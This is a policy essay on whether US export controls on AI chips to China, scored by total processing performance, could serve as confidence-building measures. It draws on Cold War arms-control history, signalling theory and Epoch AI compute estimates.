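# Can export controls on AI chips serve as confidence-building measures between rival states?

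## AI chips and how a state controls their export

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The controls are aimed mostly at China, its main rival in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

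Confidence-building measures are steps rival states take to share information, cooperate or restrain themselves, so that each has less reason to fear the other. A chip control can certainly deny a rival something, but whether it can also reassure the rival is much less clear. That depends a good deal on which chips the control covers, who decides on a sale, and what the buyer has to promise.

### The chips and the states that supply them

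Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them for video games, but the core of AI work is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once. That makes it far better suited to the job than an ordinary processor, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Developers need the chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data. They also need them for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

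The number of chips a developer has matters as much as their quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the computing needs of large models double every six to ten months, while Nvidia's data-centre chips took about 1.4 years to double in speed on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A developer therefore cannot stay at the frontier through better chips alone and must also buy many more of them. Better algorithms reduce the compute (the amount of computing power) that a given ability requires, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still expects whoever has the most compute to stay ahead.

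Armed forces are interested in the same chips because the hardware is not limited to civilian uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

The leading AI chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American, but making the chips also depends on companies in other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory used with them, and Japan is a major supplier of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls also cover those machines. China has its own designers, most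 notably Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's.

### How the rules score a chip

BIS does not control chips by brand name. It gives each one a score, total processing performance (TPP), and the 2023 rule defines it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which computes A × B + C. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies, usually 8 or 16. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length usually gives the same result for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

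Some chips can skip over zeros in the data, a technique called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the speed they reach that way. BIS counts only the speed on dense data, with no skipping, so the advertised speed can be higher than the one BIS uses.

The H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2024, shows why this matters. Nvidia's own specifications give it 1,979 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) at 16 bits. A footnote in the datasheet, which the cloud company AceCloud reproduces in *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026), reads "With sparsity". Nvidia's version of sparsity requires half the numbers to be zero and doubles the speed, so the dense figure is 989.5 teraflops, and:

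989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figures give the same result (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the same formula and gets 15,824 for the H100, an older Nvidia chip with the same 16-bit speed; the small difference is due to rounding. Anyone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and place the H200 well above BIS's current ceiling of 21,000 for chips it will consider licensing for export to China.

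Nvidia built the weaker H20 for the Chinese market. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its 16-bit speed as 148 teraflops, a dense figure, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The 2023 rule puts any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its top category. A lower category begins at 2,400 for chips above a certain density, and the H20 falls 32 points below that line, almost certainly by design. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it so that makers could not avoid control by selling many small, efficient chips instead of one big one. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more are also controlled if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 uses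 the same 814-square-millimetre design as the H100, so its density is about 2.9, below that threshold.

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. In the table, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP but five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) calculated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. BIS has since added a bandwidth limit alongside TPP in its rule on sales to China.

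### One licence application, from classification to conditions

Suppose that an American distributor wants to ship servers full of H200s to an internet company in Shanghai.

The distributor first classifies the goods. Every listed item has an Export Control Classification Number, which is 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, which puts it in the top category, 3A090.a.

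It then looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China (Hong Kong counts as China), Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS names Macau separately and treats it the same way. A chip in 3A090.a needs a licence for all of these places and for many others that BIS regards as risky.

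Whether a sale needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. If the Shanghai company had ordered the servers for a subsidiary in Europe, the distributor would still have needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced that requirement in November 2023 and confirmed it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether it still applied. The distributor also has to check that the buyer and the intended use do not fall under a separate prohibition, such as the one on military end users.

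The outcome of the application depends on the review policy, the standard that officials apply before they look at the merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its own facts. The 2023 rule gave most buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries a third policy, a presumption of approval. For a chip like the H200 going to China, the policy was a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This change covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, and the exporter has to supply a set of certifications. The presumption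 of denial still applies if the distributor leaves out the certifications or if the servers are for the Chinese company's European subsidiary.

BIS reviews and decides on licence applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under case-by-case review, an exporter's application is considered but may still be denied. BIS expected the January change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

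An approved licence comes with conditions, which can limit who uses the chips, restrict resale or require reports. For the H200, the exporter must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before they leave. These conditions are useful only to the extent that someone can check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the controls assume officials can confirm who is using a chip after the sale and notice when one is diverted through a third country, but do not give them the means to do either.

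The standards, the agencies and the decision in this procedure are all American.

### Why American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A reseller in Malaysia might sell an H200 made in Taiwan to a buyer in China without the chip ever entering the United States. US law would still apply.

First, American goods remain under US jurisdiction wherever they are, as do many foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. BIS controls exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

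The other reason is the foreign direct product rule, which puts a foreign-made item under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including one that a Chinese company designs and has made in Taiwan. A foreign firm that ignores the rule risks penalties and losing the American technology its factory depends on. The advanced-computing version of the rule now applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that scope in its latest revision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

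The Malaysian reseller would therefore need a licence from BIS, and would almost certainly not get one, because the January 2026 change left reexports to China under a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States before it can legally go to China.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS required licences for sending advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment to China, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation.
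- October 2023: BIS rebuilt the chip thresholds around TPP and density, and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Within weeks, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which the developer keeps private) under export control for the first time.
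- April to July 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence for China, although the chip was below the published thresholds. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.
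- January 15, 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. This put into effect President Trump's announcement of December 8, 2025, which JD Supra summarises as sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.
- November 2026: BIS began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally withdrew most of the diffusion rule. Until then it had followed a position dating from 2009, that renting out computing power was not an export at all, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

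Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend in this sequence, with BIS expanding the controls "in fits and starts". The controls now cover more countries, more kinds of company and rented computing as well as shipped hardware, but the performance ceiling for chips China may buy has risen. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 2026 change cuts the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best uncontrolled one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, which is also the ratio between the H200's TPP and the H20's. They count the H200 as uncontrolled, although every sale of one to China still needs a licence.

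## What makes a measure confidence-building

The term confidence-building measure (CBM) comes from Cold War arms control, where its meaning is fairly settled. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the standard UN definition, which describes CBMs as "planned procedures" meant to prevent fighting, keep a crisis from growing, lower military tension and build trust between countries. CBMs are voluntary, and a state that drops one faces political rather than legal consequences.

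*Military Confidence-Building Measures*, guidance from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the short-term aim of confidence-building measures (CBMs) as adjusting "potentially inaccurate perceptions" of another state's military motives. A CBM can help a state that fears its rival more than the facts warrant, but it can do little for one that already judges its rival correctly. For chips, this means that if American officials do intend to keep China behind in AI for good, no inspection or notification should persuade Chinese officials otherwise.

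CBMs do not require friendship, though. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) says that building trust often takes sustained political investment, whereas confidence-building measures can work even where trust is low. An older version of the UNODA guidance adds that the states need not agree about their security situation or have equal forces, but they must share a desire to avoid escalation or conflict.

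### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

Modern confidence-building measures grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and their leaders had no quick way to reach each other. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline with two telegraph links, one by wire and one by radio. Leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

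In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships operating near each other and provided for regular consultations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) judges that the agreement lowered the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language in 1975 with the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states adopted at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The states worried about large military exercises because an army that has already moved tens of thousands of troops into the field for a drill can attack with hardly any warning. The OSCE, which grew out of the conference, recounts that the states agreed to notify one another before any exercise of 25,000 or more troops. They could also invite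 observers, but no state had a right to send observers uninvited.

States took eleven more years to agree on that right. When a follow-up conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, the NATO members proposed longer notice, lower thresholds and on-site inspection within a week. Delegations then spent most of the next eighteen months arguing about what the conference was for. The Stockholm Document of 1986 set out measures that states could verify and tied limits on troop numbers to advance notice. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), which the same states negotiated from March 1989 to November 1990, developed these measures further and added others, including annual exchanges of military information.

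In each of these agreements, every state accepted the duties it asked of the others. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, for example, notified each other of their military exercises.

The United Nations Disarmament Commission adopted guidelines on CBMs by consensus in 1988. According to the United Nations (1988) yearbook, delegates thought a universal model unworkable because a measure has to fit the particular threat. That leaves room, in principle, for CBMs about computing hardware.

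CBMs have a mixed record outside Europe. India and China agreed on measures for their disputed border in 1996 and 2005, but their soldiers clashed there in 2020. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre think the agreements probably still kept the death toll down, since both sides mostly avoided using firearms (*AI and International Stability*, Center for a New American Security, 2021).

### Transparency, cooperation and constraint

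Puscas sorts CBMs into actions to take and actions to avoid. Transparency and cooperation measures are actions to take, and constraint measures are actions to avoid.

Under a transparency measure, states tell each other what they are doing. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, have agreed to declare their research centres, their biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and their vaccine factories. Many do not send in the forms, partly because they lack trained staff but mostly, Puscas reports, because they lack the will. Even honest declarations can increase distrust, because a rival may mistake an overworked ministry's errors for lies.

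Through cooperation measures, states act together or set up the means to do so. In 2016, for example, the OSCE countries agreed to name contact points that other governments can reach about problems in cyberspace.

Constraint measures limit what a state does. The 1999 Vienna Document, for example, limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold in three calendar years. States have promoted constraints less often than the other two types in worldwide talks, and more often in bilateral or regional ones. Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if its original wording calls for restraint, because almost any promise to do one thing implies a promise not to do the opposite.

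An export control superficially resembles a constraint, because the issuer (the state that imposes it) refrains from selling something. Under the Vienna Document, a state limits its own large exercises, which are what its neighbours fear. A chip control instead limits what the target (the state whose access it restricts) can build, and leaves the issuer's own AI programme alone. Puscas (2022) noted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that CBMs need not limit a country's development of AI. Denial controls such as the American rules of October 2022 were meant to limit AI development in another country.

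### Can one state build confidence alone?

If one state can create a confidence-building measure (CBM) on its own, Washington could design a narrow chip control, publish its reasons and fairly call the result a CBM. Otherwise, the control would need China's participation to count as one.

Horowitz and Scharre define CBMs broadly, as "unilateral, bilateral, and/or multilateral actions" that states take to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley, extends the term to measures that AI companies carry out themselves.

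UN texts put more weight on states acting jointly. Puscas, following older UNODA guidance, writes that the procedures behind a confidence-building measure "must be jointly developed and applied". According to a UN report, the General Assembly has encouraged bilateral and regional measures "with the consent and participation of the parties concerned".

The two camps disagree less than these quotations suggest. The older UNODA guidance also allows a state to decide on a CBM unilaterally, and Puscas accepts unilateral measures. UNODA has since dropped the passage about joint procedures, and its current definition covers "any unilateral, bilateral or multilateral procedures" that involve national defence organisations.

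The claims are compatible if deciding on a measure is separate from operating it. A government can decide on its own to invite foreign officers to watch its manoeuvres, but the officers have to come, and the two armies have to agree on what the visitors may see and whom they may question. One side has to move first, but the measure will not do much until the other side takes part.

Some unilateral steps need less participation than that, because the state taking them exposes or binds itself. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the Pentagon, which adopted principles for military AI in early 2020 and so gave other states some indication of how it meant to behave. They warn that such statements "ring hollow" if the state's conduct contradicts them. An American chip control can also be unilateral, but it restricts American exporters in order to limit somebody else, whereas the Pentagon's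 principles govern its own conduct.

One item on Puscas's list of possible CBMs for AI, stronger domestic mechanisms against proliferation, could plausibly cover export controls. At a May 2024 workshop, UNIDIR asked delegates from a varied group of states to score the list from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact.

| Proposed measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
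| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Strengthen domestic counter-proliferation (unilateral) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Convene experts on proliferation and misuse (multilateral) | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses, for example in politically binding documents | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The delegates slightly preferred the multilateral version of the non-proliferation measure, but the gap is too small to mean much, and the scores reflect only the states that took part. Delegates found the strategy (first row) easiest to accept but thought it would achieve less. They thought the agreement on high-risk uses (last row) would be harder to accept but achieve more. Puscas's explanation is that a government gives up very little politically by promising to write a strategy. The pattern does not always hold, since talks between militaries scored well on both counts, but signalling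 theorists would have expected something like it.

### The security dilemma and costly signals

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the underlying problem, the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. Horowitz and Scharre see the same danger in military AI, where a state might field a badly tested system out of fear that others will deploy theirs first.

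Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when a state's means of defense look different from means of attack, because other states can then see that it is only defending itself. AI chips are far from meeting that condition, since the same H200 can train a translation model or a model that helps design weapons.

A state that wants only security would keep powerful chips away from a rival's armed forces, but so would a state that wants lasting dominance. The target of a chip control therefore has to guess which kind of state imposed it.

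In his 2005 book on trust and mistrust between states, the American political scientist Andrew Kydd explained how a state can escape this problem. It has to send a costly signal, meaning a step that a hostile state would be less likely to take than a benign one, so the step must cost a hostile state more. American controls cost American chip companies a lot of sales, but that does not reassure China, because a United States seeking dominance would accept the same losses.

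Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. The probabilities here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the target thinks it equally likely that the issuer seeks only security or seeks dominance. Suppose also that a security-seeking issuer would impose denial with probability 0.8 and a dominance-seeking one with probability 0.9. When the target sees denial, Bayes' rule gives its new estimate that the issuer is hostile:

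(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%

The estimate has barely moved from 50%. Now suppose that the issuer offers to accept mutual inspection, which a security-seeking state would do with probability 0.6 and a dominance-seeking one with probability 0.1. The target's estimate that the issuer is benign becomes:

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 86%

The same assumptions also give the result when the issuer does not take the step:

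| What the target sees | Probability if the issuer seeks security | Probability if it seeks dominance | Target's estimate that the issuer is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer imposes denial | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Issuer does not impose denial | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Issuer accepts mutual inspection | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Issuer refuses mutual inspection | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. For denial it is 0.9 to 0.8, so on these figures denial does little to confirm the target's fears but cannot relieve them.

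Mutual inspection reassures even a very suspicious target. If the target starts out 80% sure that the issuer is hostile, the issuer's acceptance of inspections raises the target's estimate of benign intent from 20% to 60%. Inspections that are easy to cheat reassure less. An issuer bent on dominance might accept them with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, and a target that began at even odds would then raise its estimate of benign intent only to about 55%.

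Defenders of chip controls can fairly reply to the first row of the table that a narrow control might be informative. An issuer that wants only security could restrict sales to military users and leave civilian trade alone, while one that wants dominance would probably restrict sales to the whole industry. If the first kind of issuer were twice as likely as the second to choose a narrow control, seeing one would raise the target's estimate of benign intent from 50% to 67%. This works only if the target can see that the control is narrow and believes it will stay narrow.

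### Four tests

The UN texts and the signalling argument together suggest four tests for whether a measure builds confidence.

1. **Accepted procedures.** The target has agreed to the way the measure works. This is the UN's point about joint procedures, and it holds even if one state proposed the measure.
2. **Information about the issuer.** The target learns something about the issuer's activities or intentions. CBMs are supposed to correct mistaken views of a rival's motives, and a measure that only gathers information about the target cannot correct the target's views.
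3. **Confirmation open to both sides.** Each state can find out whether the other is keeping to the arrangement. In 2013 a UN group of experts on outer space drew up a checklist for CBMs, which Puscas reproduces. It includes the question of who will be able to confirm that a state has carried out a measure.
4. **An obligation on the issuer.** The issuer gives something up or promises to do something, preferably something that a hostile state would refuse. Issuers will not do this lightly. Shoker and colleagues observe that states rarely limit their own capabilities without some guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

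The Commerce Department runs American chip controls, so guidance on non-military CBMs is also relevant, and it supports the same conclusion. *Overview Of Existing Confidence Building Measures As Applied To Cyberspace* lists the OSCE's criteria for a successful non-military measure, which include reciprocity, predictability and transparency.

Applying the tests to undisputed CBMs shows roughly how strict the tests are. In a mutual agreement, each state counts as an issuer.

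| | Accepted procedures | Information about the issuer | Confirmation open to both | Obligation on the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Yes | When leaders use it | Yes, either side can try the line | Yes, to maintain the link |
| Helsinki notifications (1975) | Yes | Yes | Weak, observers by invitation | Yes, though voluntary |
| Stockholm Document (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through inspection | Yes |
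| A published national AI strategy | No | Yes | Hardly | Slight |

The Stockholm measures pass all four tests, and the Helsinki ones fall a little short on confirmation. The national strategy does poorly even though Puscas counts it as a CBM, so the tests are stricter than the UN's own usage. They are better for comparing measures than for deciding which ones count as CBMs. A measure that fails one test may still do some good, but one that fails all four is unlikely to reassure anybody, even if it is excellent policy for other reasons.

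### The argument for chip controls as CBMs

The case for treating a chip control as a confidence-building measure needs something like the following premises.

1. Officials can tell the military use of AI chips from their civilian use.
2. They can check whether a buyer is keeping to the permitted use.
3. The target will accept those checks.
4. The checks lower mistrust, for the target as well as for the issuer.
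5. The issuer will keep its side of the arrangement.

A chip control can work as a confidence-building measure if all five conditions hold. The state imposing the control allows civilian sales, the target state opens its data centres to some form of checking, and each gets steady evidence that the other is keeping its promises. The obvious model is nuclear safeguards, under which states accept inspections of their nuclear material.

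Without the first premise, the issuing state cannot allow harmless sales while blocking dangerous ones, so it can only choose how much to sell. Without the second, it cannot verify a buyer's promise of civilian use. The third reflects the UN's concern with consent, because checks that the target rejects either do not happen or amount to spying.

Defenders of controls can easily overlook the fourth premise, because the word "confidence" doesn't specify whose confidence is meant. An inspection of a data centre in Shanghai gives American officials information that may reassure them, but Chinese officials learn nothing new about the United States. To lower mistrust on both sides, the arrangement would have to give China information or commitments as well.

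The fifth premise is that the measure will last. Puscas lists policy changes after a shift in domestic politics among the common ways CBMs fail. A Chinese company that rearranges its business around American conditions needs some assurance that those conditions will last, but Washington changed its chip rules several times between 2022 and 2026.

All five presuppose that the two states have a common interest for the measure to serve. In the Cold War, that interest was avoiding a nuclear war that neither side had chosen. Horowitz and Scharre argue that CBMs for cyberspace have struggled because the United States, China and Russia do not clearly share interests there. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that measures modeled on those of the Cold War will succeed today unless states adapt them. Washington and Beijing want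 opposite things from the competition over chips, but both may want to avoid a war that starts because one misjudged what the other was building. A chip control would have to serve that narrower interest to count as confidence-building.

Denial requires much less than confidence-building, because it works if the chips do not arrive, whatever the target thinks of the issuer. The following sections test the five premises against the American rules, beginning with denial controls.

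## Export controls as denial

A state that practises denial tries to keep a capability from a rival, whatever the rival promises. The American chip rule of October 2022 is an unusually clear example because officials publicly explained its aims.

### What Washington wanted in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It said China was using the same technology to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a human rights reason for the controls.

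Older controls on what Americans could do for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the person knew about the forbidden use. BIS argued that this condition had become much less effective in China. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, which makes it harder to tell which items are for military use. So BIS began to require a licence from Americans who help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even when they cannot find out what the chips are for.

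A control can build confidence only if officials can tell military use from civilian use, and BIS, which issued these controls, declared that officials often cannot do so in China. BIS made one exception, offering case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. Because eligibility depended on where the owner was headquartered, a Chinese company could not earn the same treatment through good conduct.

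The consultant Paul Triolo disputes the premise in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, calling military-civil fusion a vague policy that resembles what all militaries do and saying that the vast majority of Chinese AI applications are civilian. Even if he is right about the industry as a whole, some buyers may still be military. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, cites a New York Times investigation that found restricted chips at more than a dozen state-affiliated Chinese entities, some of them under sanctions for helping to modernise the armed forces.

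In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser gave a broader reason for controls. Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also argued that export controls could hurt adversaries and wear down their forces, and said the controls on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

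The military reason for the control would weaken if China could show that the chips were not reaching its armed forces, but nothing China could do would satisfy the goal of the largest possible lead. Triolo reports that Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, denies that the controls were designed to preserve American dominance. Wolf may be describing the drafters' intentions accurately, but Chinese officials had Sullivan's speech as evidence, and a state that wanted only security could have kept the sliding scale.

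### CoCom, the embargo of the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies had earlier used export controls to deny technology to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to agree on lists of technology that members would not sell to the bloc. The lists covered computers, telecommunications, metalworking machines and much else. The Soviet Union had no part in writing them, and CoCom had no obligations to it in return.

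Whether the embargo worked is still disputed. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, it worked "for all intents and purposes". AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* quotes the CIA economist James Noren, who recalled that his agency was "consistently bearish", partly because the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

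An official who ran the Defense Department's export control work estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated, from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and neither separates the effect of the embargo from everything else that held the Soviet Union back.

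Lind and Mastanduno think other circumstances mattered more than the embargo itself. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, and the deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets held. Allied companies also sold them technology, including the milling machines from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway that gave Soviet submarines quieter propellers. But Soviet factories, which had quotas to meet and no competitors, were bad at using what they obtained. Chinese companies are much better at it, so controls on China lack the circumstance that most helped the embargo.

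CoCom did nothing to calm the rivalry, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was still complaining that it had badly weakened East–West relations. But it didn't stop the two blocs from building confidence by other means. The hotline, the Helsinki notifications and the Stockholm inspections all date from the years of the embargo. This is mildly encouraging for chips. Washington can deny China hardware and still negotiate confidence-building measures about something else, as long as nobody expects the denial itself to provide reassurance.

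After CoCom closed in 1994, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it and came closer to being a confidence-building measure. It names no target, its 42 members include Russia, and they exchange information about their exports. Each member still decides for itself what to sell. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has since blocked updates to the control lists and used the shared information for intelligence, so a common forum does not guarantee good faith.

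### Restricting a rival, oneself or both

Denial limits only the rival. The chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China remain available to American developers.

Self-restraint means that a state limits its own capability. In November 1969, for example, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. The equivalent in AI would be for the United States to cap the size of its own training runs or data centres.

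Mutual restraint binds both sides, as the Vienna Document's limits on military exercises do. Nixon's 1969 decision to end the US offensive biological weapons programme shows why states prefer mutual restraint to unilateral restraint. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The convention gave no other state the right to inspect it.

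The four tests separate these cases fairly cleanly:

| | Accepted procedures | Information about the issuer | Confirmation open to both | Obligation on the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial (chip rule of October 2022) | No | Yes, but alarming | No | No |
| Self-restraint (biological weapons, 1969) | No | Yes | Weak, no inspection | Yes |
| Mutual restraint (Vienna Document limits) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

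BIS issued the chip rule on its own authority, without China's agreement, and put it into effect before collecting public comments. American officials can try to find out whether chips are reaching China, but Chinese officials have no American promise to check, because the rule places duties only on exporters and the American government can tighten it at any time.

Of the criteria for confidence-building measures, denial best meets the one for sharing information. BIS publishes its thresholds and its reasons, so Beijing knows what the United States will not sell and why. But this information may not reassure Beijing, since anyone there who feared that Washington wanted a permanent lead could find that fear confirmed in Sullivan's speech.

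### How far denial has slowed China

Much of the case for denial depends on whether it works. The research group Epoch AI has produced most of the recent estimates. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to trace where AI chips went. It estimates that 72% of the compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

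A single site shows how such an estimate comes about. Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, bought satellite images of the site for Epoch AI, measured the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat they could remove. That gave 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings, three of them already running. They then used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month lag before installation, to work out which chips were inside: about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so:

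105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

The 910Bs bring Horinger's total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide because much of the estimate is inferred from rooftops. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as many. Even at the upper end of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth as many as Colossus 2.

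Chip production tells a similar story. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are so much stronger that this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4%. The analysts reached the Huawei figure by adding up its supplies of memory, the part it finds hardest to get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
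|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese makers, a slower type |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign makers, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese makers, high-bandwidth |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign makers, smuggled |

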